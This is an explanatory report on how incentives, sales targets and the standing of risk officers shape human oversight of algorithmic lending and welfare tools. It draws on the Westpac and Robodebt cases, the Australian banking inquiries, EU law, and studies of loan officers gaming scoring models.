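# How pay, targets and the standing of risk officers affect decisions made with algorithmic tools

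## How firms use algorithmic tools and who checks them

Banks, insurers and public agencies use algorithmic tools to help decide who gets a loan, which claims to pay, which payments to hold back and which cases to investigate. An algorithmic tool is software that produces a score, recommendation, alert, risk estimate or action for use in a decision. These tools range from simple scorecards that add up points for income, debts and repayment history to AI agents, which are programs that work through a task in several steps and can act on the result. All of them make mistakes, and the firms and agencies that run them rely on employees to notice and correct those mistakes. Whether they do depends partly on their skill and partly on working conditions such as what their bonuses reward, how many cases they must close in a day and whom they answer to.

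Algorithmic tools are now common in finance. The European Central Bank (ECB) reported in February 2026 that more than 85% of the large banks under European supervision use AI in some form. In Britain, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which oversees how financial firms treat customers, surveyed 196 firms and found that 86% used AI, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Of the 105 firms that answered the detailed questions, 80% had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people make. About 46% had agents that carry out actions within preset rules, and only 2% had agents that start and finish actions with little human involvement at the time. No more than 9% used agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers, or planned to within a year.

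Most of these firms still rely on a person at some point between the tool and the customer. They check the tools themselves less consistently. Although 94% had firm-wide AI policies or standards, only about half reported ongoing monitoring. The firms supplied this information themselves, and the regulators presented it as evidence about the participants only.

The question throughout this report is whether anyone has the motive, the means and the power to correct a tool when it errs. Motive is what a person stands to gain or lose by objecting. Means are the time, information and skill to see the error. Power is the authority to change the decision or stop the tool. An experienced lending officer may see that a score is wrong and still approve the loan, because objecting would take an afternoon and annoy a manager.

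### One loan application

Suppose a self-employed electrician asks a bank for $40,000 to buy a van. The example is invented, but its steps are common in consumer lending.

An electrician applies for a bank loan through a broker, who earns a commission only if the bank makes the loan. The electrician takes in $95,000 a year and keeps about $60,000 after paying for materials and fuel, but the broker enters $95,000 as income on the application. A clerk at the bank should compare the application with the electrician's tax return and send it back, but the clerk has a daily quota of files and lets it pass.

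The tool correctly calculates a score of 655 from the form, but the form contains false information. The bank's modelling team built the tool, and its members earn bonuses for predicting defaults accurately and delivering on time. Before launch, a separate group of model validators should have asked how the tool performs when applicants or brokers overstate income.

The tool recommends approving a loan if the applicant's score reaches a cut-off, which the bank has set at 620, so it recommends approving an applicant who scores 655. Setting the cut-off is as much a business choice as a technical one, since a lower cut-off brings in more loans and more defaults. The head of consumer lending, whose bonus grows with the volume of loans, proposed 620. The chief risk officer's staff should resist a cut-off that is too low.

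The bank automatically approves applications that score above 680 and rejects those below 580. Applications in between go to a credit officer, who receives the electrician's file with the recommendation "approve". The officer can accept the recommendation or override it by making a different decision. The officer would find the mistake by spending an hour on the bank statements, but accepting the recommendation takes a minute, and the officer's targets are based on the number of files closed. These conditions encourage automation bias, the tendency to follow a tool's output without checking it enough.

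Many real applications never reach such an officer. In the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), 13 banks described their practice to supervisors. AI models generally supported human decisions in credit scoring, but banks often automated decisions on small retail loans. The banks also disagreed on what a "human in the loop" does. At some, the person only explained the decision to customers who asked. Human oversight means that people who can change or stop a tool's output monitor and correct the tool, so explaining its decisions is not enough.

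In the invented case, the officer approves the loan. Eight months later the electrician misses two payments, and the loan appears in the analysts' comparison of scores with repayments. The analysts should take the pattern to the modelling team, and someone should trace it back to the brokers. This comparison can reveal wrong approvals but not wrong rejections, because the bank never learns how a rejected applicant would have repaid. A complaint or a deliberate check of rejected files might expose a wrong rejection, but the lending business has little reason to look for one.

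Everyone who let the error through did roughly what their pay rewarded. The pay in the example is realistic. Hayne (2019) found in *Final Report* that incentive schemes throughout Australian finance measured sales and profit but not compliance with the law.

### The three lines

Large banks commonly divide their staff into three lines. The first line is the business units, which are responsible for the risks they take. It includes the head of lending, the clerk and the credit officer. The second line challenges the first. It contains the risk function, whose staff set limits and measure risks under a chief risk officer, and the compliance function, whose staff check that the firm obeys laws, rules and codes of conduct. Model validators usually belong to the second line too. Internal auditors form the third line and check the other two.

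The broker is outside all three, as is any supplier that sells the bank its tool. Suppliers matter more than they used to. DIGIT reported that in the British survey, third parties supplied 39% of AI systems but 53% of those that firms rated highly material, and 34% of respondents cited limited transparency into external systems as a constraint on using them. A validator who cannot see how a tool works has less evidence to support an objection.

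Laker, Broadbent and Samuel (2018) reported in *Prudential Inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia* that in the first half of 2017 the bank discovered second-line staff in its home-lending business were reviewing files, verifying information and making credit decisions. This was all first-line work. Staff cannot independently review their own decisions, and time spent on first-line work leaves them less time to challenge the first line. In February 2018 the bank restructured its retail risk team and moved staff and activities to the first line. Laker and colleagues accepted that no single version of the three lines suits every bank, but held that the business must keep responsibility for its own risks and that the first two lines must stay clearly separate.

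AI has added new jobs to this scheme, but it is still unsettled who should do the checking. Some of the larger banks in the ECB workshops had central first-line teams that supply AI models to the rest of the firm, and some gave named staff in the first or second line a veto over new uses. Most had assessed whether their systems complied with the European Union's AI Act, but they typically relied on the developers' assessments or on a reading of their policies. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) wrote in *AI's impact on banking* that oversight by the second and third lines may need further development, and warned against generalising from so small a sample.

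How much a second-line objection counts depends on the standing of the person who makes it. Standing is the practical power of risk and compliance officers, and its signs are rank, reporting line, pay, budget, access to the board and the right to stop something. It also depends on the kind of risk. If the electrician defaults, the bank suffers a credit loss, which is a financial risk like market or liquidity risk, and the bank has long experience of putting numbers on it. The false income figure belongs to non-financial risk, which has three parts in the definitions that Laker and colleagues adopted:

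- Operational risk is the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events.
- Compliance risk is the risk of penalties, financial loss or damage to reputation when a bank breaks laws, rules or codes.
- Conduct risk is the risk of inappropriate, unethical or unlawful behaviour by managers or employees.

The three overlap. Lending to someone who cannot afford the loan may be all of them at once, and it may stay profitable for years. A score does not settle whether a firm can do something or whether it should. The panel treated these as separate questions, and law and regulation settle only the first.

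### Two Australian inquiries

Two inquiries show in unusual detail how these roles work under commercial pressure. They examined sales, advice, fees, insurance and compliance rather than algorithmic tools, but their account of who had reason to object and who had the authority to do so is also relevant to decisions made with those tools.

Prime Minister Malcolm Turnbull had repeatedly rejected an inquiry into Australia's banks, but by late November 2017 backbench politicians were close to forcing one, according to Fox Business' *Australia's Biggest Banks Pivot, Call for Financial Inquiry*. On 30 November the four largest banks, which had also opposed an inquiry, asked the government to act to end the political uncertainty. ANZ's *Joint CEOs and Chairs letter* (2017) still described further inquiries as "costly and unnecessary distractions". The government announced the Hayne Royal Commission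 the same day and barred it from studying financial stability or the resilience of banks, according to the Australian Treasury's *Royal Commission* (2017). Kenneth Hayne, a former High Court judge, could examine misconduct and conduct below community standards at banks, insurers, pension funds and intermediaries. He could also examine whether risk management, recruitment or pay had caused it, and whether regulators were effective. He delivered his final report in February 2019.

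The inquiry into Commonwealth Bank was narrower. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, announced it in August 2017 after a run of scandals at the country's largest bank. These included fees for advice that customers never received, insurance that relied on an outdated definition of a heart attack, and legal action by AUSTRAC, the financial intelligence agency, over breaches of money-laundering rules. APRA asked a panel of three to examine the bank's governance, culture and accountability, including its pay and its handling of staff concerns. The panel had about six months, concentrated on the previous five years and left out financial advice. In its April 2018 report, the panel found, among other things, that concerns about non-financial risk carried little weight at the bank. APRA responded by adding A$1 billion to the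 bank's minimum capital requirement and accepting the bank's legally enforceable promise to reform (APRA, 2018).

The panel was closer to the supervisor, APRA, than Hayne was. Hayne's terms of reference covered the regulators, including APRA, while the panel's covered only the bank. Panel member John Laker had chaired APRA until 2014, and APRA staff worked on the inquiry alongside consultants from Oliver Wyman. This is no reason to doubt what the panel found inside the bank, much of which the bank conceded, but it makes the panel's report a poor source on failures of supervision.

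### What each kind of evidence can show

The records of an inquiry can establish who in a firm knew of a problem, when they knew and why they did not act on it, which hardly any other research can do. Laker and colleagues interviewed more than 90 current and former directors and staff, reviewed over 10,000 documents and received about 6,000 replies to a staff survey. The Royal Commission heard 134 witnesses over 68 days, according to Banking Day's *Final words, Hayne retires for summer*.

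A weakness of inquiry reports is that they study failures. The Royal Commission into Misconduct in the Banking, Superannuation and Financial Services Industry's *Final Report* (2019) counts 10,323 public submissions about past conduct, and Commissioner Hayne picked case studies to illustrate the kinds of conduct people had complained about. He concluded that the pursuit of personal gain helped drive the conduct in almost every case. This is a persuasive account of those cases. But if sales bonuses ran throughout the industry, as Hayne also found, then they were present in branches where nothing went wrong, and we cannot tell from the cases alone how much misconduct the bonuses added. Hindsight is also a problem, because a warning that looks obvious in an inquiry's report may have been one of hundreds a manager received.

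Experiments can test whether pay causes a change in decisions. A researcher might give 400 people the same loan files and the same tool, plant errors in its scores, and pay half the group for closing files and the other half for making correct decisions. If people are assigned to the groups at random, a large enough difference in the errors they catch must come from the pay. Experiments on human reviewers follow this logic, but they simplify the workplace. The participants are often not loan officers, they have no manager to please or promotion to lose, and they may see more errors in an hour than an officer sees in a month. The results can therefore be reliable about the direction of an effect but a poor guide to its size in a bank.

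Statistical studies of banks include those that did not fail. A researcher can collect data on a few hundred banks and test whether those with a senior, well-paid chief risk officer lost less in a crisis. If they did, the officer may have prevented losses, or a cautious board may have both hired a strong officer and lent carefully, in which case the officer made little difference. Following the same banks over time helps distinguish these explanations, as does a change in the law that forces only some banks to reorganise, but doubt about cause usually remains. The studies also depend on what banks publish, which is typically a risk officer's title, pay and committee seats, and hardly ever the number of loans or models the officer stopped.

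## Deciding which cases a person must review

A firm has to decide which cases a person will review, and that person's skill and diligence can affect only those cases. At the invented bank that lent to the electrician, a credit officer saw only applications that scored between 580 and 680. If the broker had inflated the income enough to raise the score to 690, the bank would have made the loan without anyone reading the application.

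A firm can involve people in three main ways. Staff can approve every case before the decision takes effect. They can monitor the tool and handle exceptions, the cases that the firm's rules take out of the automatic process. Or they can set the tool's aims and limits and later review totals, such as default rates, complaints and successful appeals. The table compares the three for an invented lender that receives 1,000 applications a day. In this example, a careful review takes 20 minutes, reviewers work eight hours a day and the rules refer one application in ten to them.

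| | Approve each case | Handle exceptions | Set aims and review totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | About 42 reviewers | About 4 reviewers, plus staff to maintain the rules | A few analysts |
| Speed | Hours or days for every customer | Seconds for nine in ten, hours or days for the rest | Seconds for every customer |
| Errors people can catch | A false or missing fact in any file, before the bank lends | The same errors, but only in referred files | Patterns across files, such as one broker's customers defaulting unusually often |
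| Errors people are likely to miss | Patterns that no single file reveals | Any error in a file that triggers no rule | Single errors, and harm that leaves no trace in the totals |

The cost of having a person approve every case depends heavily on how long reviewers spend on each file. At two minutes per file, four reviewers could approve all 1,000 applications, but they would have no time to read a bank statement. A firm in which a person approves every decision may therefore do less checking than one that sends a tenth of its cases to people.

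Police in Durham, England, began using a tool in 2017 that graded suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision but frequently followed the tool, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions use personal data. The EDPS argues that a decision is in effect automated if the operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. It considers oversight of a running system the most consequential kind, because a person can still step in before the output takes effect. Reviews of aggregate results come too late for the customers already affected, though they may be the only way to see a pattern.

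### Referral rules

A referral rule is a condition that moves a case from the automatic process to a person's queue. Typical conditions are a score near the cut-off, documents that conflict, an unusually large sum or a decision that could seriously harm the customer.

Score bands send reviewers the cases that the tool separates least reliably. They miss cases with a high score and a false input, such as the electrician's application at 690. A rule that compares the stated income with the tax return would catch that error at any score.

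The EDPS warns that a system may register high uncertainty and still proceed, particularly if its designers gave it no explicit mechanism for passing the case to a person. Firms sometimes assume that a tool will refer unusual cases without being designed to do so. In the EDPS's example, a welfare tool should alert an official when income records conflict with what a claimant declared.

Rules catch only the kinds of error that someone has anticipated. To find the others, a firm can read a random sample of the automatic decisions. The lender in the table decides 900 applications a day without review. Reading 1% of them would take three hours a day for nine files. If 2% of the automatic files contained a serious error, careful reviewers would find about one every five or six days. The sample should include rejections, because the firm has no repayment records to check them against.

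Each referral takes staff time and may delay a sale, so the head of lending has a reason to narrow the rules whenever the queue grows. Someone outside the lending business should have to agree to such changes. That person needs to know how many cases each rule refers and how often reviewers change the result.

### Westpac's automated home loans

Between December 2011 and March 2015, the Australian bank Westpac made 261,987 home loans that an automated system had conditionally approved and no credit officer had assessed. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which enforces consumer credit law, sued the bank in 2017. The law required lenders to assess whether a loan would be unsuitable for the borrower, and ASIC argued that Westpac's system had not done so. The appeal judgment, the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Westpac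 Banking Corporation* (2020), describes the system in detail.

Borrowers declared their living expenses on a form. The system applied more than 200 rules to the information and then approved the application conditionally, declined it or referred it to a credit officer. Westpac still valued the property and verified the borrower's income after a conditional approval. The dispute over living expenses concerned two of the rules.

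The serviceability rule calculated what a borrower would have left each month:

Surplus = income − (loan repayments + other commitments + benchmark living expenses + buffer for higher interest rates)

The living expenses in this sum came from a statistical benchmark, the Household Expenditure Measure, not from the borrower's form. The benchmark added median spending on basic items to a low level of spending on some discretionary ones, and left out everything else. Any shortfall sent the application to a credit officer if the borrower needed mortgage insurance. For other borrowers, the shortfall had to be above A$400.

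The 70% rule did use the form. It referred an application if the declared living expenses exceeded 70% of the borrower's verified income, whatever the size of the loan.

An application could pass both rules and still leave a question that only the borrower could answer. Suppose a family has A$8,000 a month after tax and declares A$5,000 of living expenses. The benchmark for such a household is A$3,000, and repayments, other commitments and the buffer come to A$4,500. The serviceability rule uses the benchmark and gives a surplus of A$500, but the family's own figures give a shortfall of A$1,500. The declared expenses are 62.5% of income, so the 70% rule does not send the file to a credit officer either. The loan may still be suitable if the family can cut its spending by A$1,500 a month without substantial hardship, but no one reviews the file and asks whether it can.

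About a fifth of the borrowers had declared expenses above the benchmark. ASIC also objected to how Westpac assessed loans on which borrowers paid only interest at first. The bank calculated repayments as if borrowers would repay the principal over the full term. ASIC's *Westpac admits to breaching responsible lending obligations when providing home loans* gives the example of a 30-year loan of A$500,000 at 5.24% with ten interest-only years. Westpac assumed repayments of A$2,758 a month, but the borrower would have to pay A$3,366 a month once the interest-only period ended.

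In September 2018 the bank agreed to admit breaches and pay A$35 million. Westpac (2018) accepted that about 10,500 of the loans should have gone to a credit officer. It did not admit that any were unsuitable, and said they had performed as well as or better than its other home loans. The Federal Court refused to approve the settlement, and ASIC lost the case at trial.

The trial judge, Justice Perram, reasoned that declared expenses alone reveal little, because many borrowers can spend less once they have a mortgage. Other sections of the law already prohibited unsuitable loans, and in his view they left the method of assessment to the lender. In June 2020 the appeal court upheld the result two to one. Justices Gleeson and Lee held that a lender had to make reasonable inquiries and assess suitability, but that the law did not prescribe how to use each answer. They also accepted that the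 70% rule took account of declared expenses for every applicant, including those it did not refer. Lee added that Parliament should express a duty clearly if breaking it carries a penalty.

Justice Middleton dissented because, in his view, the 70% rule only sorted applicants between two processes, and a benchmark could not show whether a particular borrower could afford a particular loan. All three judges rejected the complaint about interest-only loans. ASIC decided not to appeal to the High Court, according to *ASIC concedes to Westpac responsible lending ruling* (Simpkins, 2020).

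ASIC never identified an unsuitable loan, so the case is no evidence that the benchmark harmed borrowers. It does establish that that law allowed a lender to leave borrowers' own spending figures out of its affordability calculation. The 10,500 loans were a concession in a failed settlement, but they give an idea of how much work wider referral would have required. They come to about 270 a month, or 4% of the automated loans, and two full-time officers could have read them all if each file took an hour.

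### Robodebt

The Robodebt scheme went further and took staff out of a check that had depended on them. Australia's Department of Human Services paid social security benefits that varied with a person's income in each fortnight. Its compliance officers had the job of investigating discrepancies and contacting the people concerned, according to AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023). In 2015 the department began to automate this work. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out the method:

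1. The system took a person's annual employment income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's fortnights.
2. It compared this average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits.
3. If the average was higher, the department invited the person to show that they had not under-reported.
4. If the person failed to show this, the department demanded repayment.

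Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, loses the job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. The system averages the A$26,000 over the whole year, giving A$1,000 a fortnight, and so calculates A$13,000 of undeclared income for the time on benefits. An official could have resolved the discrepancy by asking for the dates of employment, but the department left that work to the recipient. AIhub quotes the royal commission that later examined the scheme as finding "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" in its online phase.

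The government adopted the scheme as a savings measure in its May 2015 budget. The package that included it was meant to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through income matching, according to the royal commission's report as reproduced by Barnold Law (2023). The department wanted to do as many compliance interventions in a week as it usually did in a year, according to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare*. Checking every case by hand at that rate would have taken roughly 50 times the staff.

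A savings target also discourages review because wrong debts count as savings until someone checks them. In an invented example, a budget counts on A$300 million from 200,000 debts of A$1,500 each. If one officer can check 500 cases a year, checking them all in a year takes 400 officers, who cost A$48 million at A$120,000 each. If they find that 30% of the debts are wrong, the agency loses another A$90 million of expected savings. Together, these amounts are nearly half of the budgeted sum. Managers who answer for the target therefore lose more from review when the tool makes more mistakes. A bank has a similar problem if its staffing budget assumes that a tool will decide nine applications in ten, because every additional referral then counts as an overrun.

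The Robodebt scheme saved A$406 million of a planned A$4.7 billion and cost A$971 million, according to AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down*. The A$4.7 billion probably includes measures added after the 2015 package. In the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*, the responsible minister read from the royal commission's report that the net cost to the government was about A$565 million. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. AAP reported that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people.

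Missing reviewers were only part of the failure. The Department of Social Services, responsible for welfare policy, had legal advice from 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. According to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful Robodebt Royal Commission findings*, it raised the need for legislative change with the Department of Human Services in January and February 2015. The proposal that ministers approved that March disclosed neither the averaging nor the legal problem. In 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues at the Department of Social Services while the proposal was being prepared, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, an independent investigator of government agencies, in 2017. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct.

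The department paused the scheme in January 2017 and restarted it after the Ombudsman concluded in April that the scheme complied with the law. It ran until shortly after the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that parts of the averaging process were unlawful.

Putting a person back into the Robodebt process would not have been enough, because officials instructed to apply averages would have approved many of the same debts. They would also have needed permission to reject averaging. The royal commission nevertheless called the removal of the human element "a key factor in the harm it did", as quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*.

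The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments document the data and assumptions behind the savings they expect from compliance measures, and give them to the finance department to test. To be useful, the estimates should account for the cost of reviewing cases and the debts that reviewers will probably cancel. The commission also recommended a clear way for people to seek review, publication of algorithms and business rules so that independent experts can examine them, and a body with power to audit automated decisions.

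### European law on human review

EU law deals with the human role more directly than the credit law in the Westpac case. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions necessary for a contract, but the person affected can then generally ask for human intervention.

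Because of the word "solely", a firm might add a quick human sign-off and treat the decision as a human one. The EDPS advises against this as a practical matter, not as a legal interpretation. It argues that if operators rely heavily on a tool's recommendations, the firm should presume the process is automated and set up effective oversight. The EU's Court of Justice has also given weight to meaningful intervention. *Better together* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) cites the court's SCHUFA judgment, on credit scores, as one of two rulings that link human intervention to the fairness of automated decisions.

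Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include most tools for assessing individuals' creditworthiness. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and overseers must be able to understand and respond to anomalies in a system's output. Corrêa and colleagues criticise how the Act divides duties between the companies that supply AI systems and those that use them, and its lack of provisions on how an organisation should arrange oversight or how long oversight should last. A bank could therefore appoint a capable overseer but leave in place the quotas and bonuses that discourage that person from intervening.

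### AI agents that take many linked actions

An AI agent might take 40 actions on one loan application. It could open the attachments, copy figures from them, request a credit report, calculate affordability, write to the broker, draft a recommendation and release the money. A lender with 1,000 applications a day would have 40,000 actions to review. At one minute per action, it would need about 83 full-time reviewers, twice as many as it would need to review every application carefully.

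Small error rates also add up over a long sequence. If each action is correct 99.5% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that all 40 are correct is 0.995 to the power of 40, or about 82%, so nearly one application in five would contain an error. In practice the errors are linked. An agent that copies $95,000 as the electrician's income in its third action will use that figure in both the affordability calculation and the recommendation, so a reviewer who reads only the recommendation will find no inconsistency in the numbers.

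Firms therefore have to choose where in the sequence to intervene. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, separate prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, and distinguish an agent's access to data from its authority to act. They use the term "action control" for limits, applied when an agent acts, on what it may infer, which tools it may use and what it may do with them.

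A lender could use all three forms of human involvement within one loan application. A person would approve actions that are hard to reverse or that seriously affect the customer, such as releasing the money or rejecting the application. Fixed limits would stop the agent and refer the case to a person if, for example, the agent tried to pay an unfamiliar account or changed an income figure after the credit check. Staff would review the remaining actions by checking samples and totals. Nearly half of the firms in the British regulators' survey already had agents that act within preset rules.

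The person who approves the payment needs to see where the figures came from. Darapaneni and colleagues propose a record that links the source data to each recommendation, decision and action and its effect, with an entry whenever one agent hands work to another. With this record, a reviewer could trace the $95,000 back to the broker's form and compare it with the tax return. The lender also has to plan for someone stopping an agent halfway. The agent may already have told the broker that the loan is approved, in which case a member of staff will have to find and correct that message.

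## Finding where sales targets distort the tool's inputs

The broker who overstated the electrician's income stood to earn a commission, and many of the people who enter figures into scoring tools have a similar financial interest. A scoring model can be accurate when its inputs are true and still approve bad loans, because staff can learn which entries lead to approval. Paying them by loan volume gives them a reason to use that knowledge.

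### How staff get a weak application past a sound model

Loan officers sell loans and also enter customers' details. At the invented bank, an officer enters an application that scores 612 against a cut-off of 620. The officer has spent an hour with the customer and will earn nothing if the application is rejected. If the scorecard adds a point for every $1,000 less of other debt, leaving out a $9,000 car loan raises the score to 621. If the system accepts repeated submissions, an officer who doesn't know the formula can change one figure at a time until the recommendation changes.

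Officers can change some entries more easily than others. An employee's income comes from a payslip, and the credit score comes from a credit bureau, which collects repayment records from lenders. But living costs, the stability of a self-employed person's earnings and the quality of a small firm's management depend on what the customer says or what the officer thinks. An officer could settle every doubt about these in the customer's favour without ever entering a figure that an auditor could call false.

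Staff can also get an application past the cut-off by changing the application itself. They can propose a longer loan with lower monthly repayments, add a relative as co-borrower or move the customer to a product with a lower cut-off. Some of this is good service, since a longer term can make a loan affordable. At the invented bank, raising a score above 680 also avoids a credit officer's review.

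### A bank that kept every attempt

Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, studied 242,011 consumer loan applications that 5,634 officers at a major European bank handled between May 2008 and June 2010. The bank's model rated applicants from 1 (best) to 24 (worst) on recorded facts alone, and automatically rejected anyone rated worse than a cut-off. Officers could not override a rejection, but they could change the inputs and ask for a new rating.

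An officer could earn a bonus of up to 25% of salary, which grew with the volume and terms of the officer's loans. Defaults did not reduce it. The bank also ranked its officers at least once a week. Its risk function checked the documents for a random sample of loans, but nobody checked each loan before the bank granted it. The official systems kept only the last attempt at each application. One risk management system kept every attempt, but officers generally did not know this, and the risk function had rarely used the system.

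That system held these five attempts at a €4,000 loan on 4 May 2009, when applicants needed a rating of 11 or better:

| Time | Monthly income | Liabilities | Rating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4:03 pm | €1,900 | €23,000 | 12 | System rejected it |
| 4:14 pm | €1,950 | €23,000 | 12 | System rejected it |
| 4:15 pm | €1,950 | €10,000 | 11 | Passed, but the officer rejected it |
| 31 seconds later | €1,950 | €19,000 | 12 | System rejected it |
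| 4:16 pm | €1,950 | €10,000 | 11 | Accepted |

The officer went back to €10,000 less than a minute after entering €19,000, which is hard to explain as a correction.

One file could be an exception, so a change the bank made on 1 January 2009 is better evidence. Worried about the economy, the bank tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11 but left the model, the bonus scheme and the sales targets unchanged. An application first rated 12 passed before that date and failed after it, and the average number of attempts at such applications rose from 1.93 to 2.76. For applications first rated 1 to 10, the average barely changed.

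About 16% of the applications that failed at first, roughly 5,600, ended with a passing rating. Only 0.4% of those that passed at first ended with a failing one. The changes were mostly in the financial score, which combined income, costs, assets and liabilities and was the part of the rating that officers could most easily influence. The credit bureau's score and the customer's account history hardly changed.

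A retry can also be an honest correction, since officers make typing errors and have more reason to look for one in a rejected file. To test this, Berg and colleagues compared defaults in the first 12 months. If retries only corrected mistakes, loans with the same final rating should default about equally often, however many attempts they took. Under the old cut-off, loans that finished at rating 14 after more than two attempts defaulted 12.1% of the time, against 7.1% for those that took one or two. Under the new cut-off, the figures at rating 11 were 10.1% and 7.8%. There was no clear difference at ratings further from the cut-off.

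Other details point to manipulation. Loans defaulted more often when officers had made their attempts in quick succession, and also when they had entered lower debts or costs for the customer between attempts. Defaults were not more common after increases in income or assets, which officers had to document. The first rating predicted defaults, and the later change to it did not improve the prediction.

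These are differences between groups of loans, so they cannot show which retries were dishonest. The data also come from one bank during a financial crisis, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020) reported in the published version of the study, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, that manipulation was widespread among officers and that low performers did more of it towards the end of the year. They estimated that the incentives cut the bank's return on equity, its profit relative to shareholders' funds, by 1.5 percentage points.

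### Sales pressure without false entries

Paying staff by volume can also damage decisions when every recorded figure is true. *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) examined a controlled experiment in which a large American bank paid some loan officers by the volume of loans they made. Those officers made 31% more loans, and the average loan was 15% larger. The default rate rose by 24%, but the approved borrowers looked no different on paper, so an audit of the inputs would have found little wrong with these loans. The officers gave more weight to hard information, meaning facts that fit on a form, and less to soft information, such as an impression that a customer's business was in trouble.

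Having a second person check a loan officer's judgement can make the officer's own reports less accurate. Brown, Schaller and colleagues (2015), in *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms*, found that internal control led officers in small-business lending to propose inflated ratings for their clients. An officer who expects a colleague to lower a rating has a reason to start high. A risk officer should therefore keep both the proposed and the final rating, because the final rating alone will not show this habit.

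Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008) found in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* that loan officers at a commercial bank wrote more accurate reports, with more bad news about the chances of repayment, when they expected to hand a borrower over to a new officer. An officer's career suffered less if they reported a problem themselves than if their successor exposed it.

### Banks that set their own capital requirements

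A bank as a whole can also gain from an input that is too favourable. Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, known as capital, so that shareholders bear losses before depositors or taxpayers do. International rules called Basel II, which took effect in 2007, let banks calculate the required amount with their own models once a supervisor had approved the models. These models estimate the probability that a borrower will default within a year, and a lower estimate reduces the capital a bank must hold.

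Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used the gradual introduction of these rules in Germany to test whether they made banks' risk estimates less accurate. For several years, two banks could lend to the same firm and both estimate its probability of default, while only one had to use its estimate to set its capital. Estimates were 22 to 29% lower when they determined capital, which reduced the capital requirement for a typical firm by 12.5 to 17.5%. Behn and colleagues calculated that capital requirements for these loans would have risen by €34.7 billion, or 76%, if banks had used actual default rates.

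The banks did not charge less interest on the loans their models rated as safer, which suggests they knew the risk. But Behn and colleagues did not accuse them of fraud. The gap appeared in loans made after a bank moved to the new system, and risk estimates for existing borrowers did not fall when their loans were moved to it. The researchers favour the explanation that banks used the freedom the rules gave them, but accept that others are possible.

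Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared 15 large US banks' estimates for loans that several banks had made jointly. Banks with less capital reported lower default probabilities for the same borrowers, by as much as one percentage point on average across a portfolio. The link with capital remained after they allowed for lasting differences between banks, such as a comfort with risk that might lead a bank to hold little capital and judge borrowers leniently regardless of the rules. It was strongest for privately held borrowers, about whom outsiders know least.

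Supervisors have since tightened the rules. In *Severity over quantity*, Beyer and Kund studied 267 inspections between 2014 and 2020 that led European supervisors to raise a bank's capital requirement because of faults in a model. The most serious faults accounted for the size of the increase, and the total number of faults mattered little. Serious faults were more common in how banks handled their data. Beyer and Kund caution that a sizeable share of models do not understate risk and that the older studies predate the current rules. Bad data handling can also result from carelessness, so these inspections are better evidence of where a model failed than of why.

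### What a bank loses by removing discretion

A bank could respond by taking officers out of the decision. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) support this in *Rise of the Machines* with a randomised experiment in car lending. Loans assessed by an algorithm earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate than loans assessed by people. People did as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but worse on complicated ones. The gap was also wider at thresholds where people's own interests were most likely to conflict with the lender's.

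Other experiments support allowing some discretion. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, gave a random half of a large group of lenders a slider to adjust a machine's credit score. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the lenders with more discretion reduced their credit risk further. These lenders were extending trade credit, which is short-term and tied to a sale of goods, so the result may not apply to bank loans. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment in which Tian Lu, a researcher at Arizona State University, found that loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question AI recommendations.

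Chen and colleagues studied a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. The company had let an AI model decide loan applications alone from 2021, but a cap on interest rates then made the model reject too many applicants for it to grow. In mid-2023, the company hired loan officers to make the final decision after reading the model's recommendation and interviewing the applicant for about half an hour.

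For loans approved in 2024, Chen and colleagues compared the profit from the officers' decisions with the profit they calculated from the model's recommendations. The officers' changes reduced profit by about 0.5% of the amount borrowed on average, but raised it in 52% of cases. The results were better when officers' notes covered matters such as a customer's suppliers, help from family or the story behind a lawsuit. They were worse when officers had personal ties to the applicant or to the colleague who had brought in the application, when they trailed their colleagues in the number of approvals, and late on Fridays, when weekly targets were due. The comparison covers only approved loans, so it leaves out any money officers saved by refusing applicants whom the model would have accepted.

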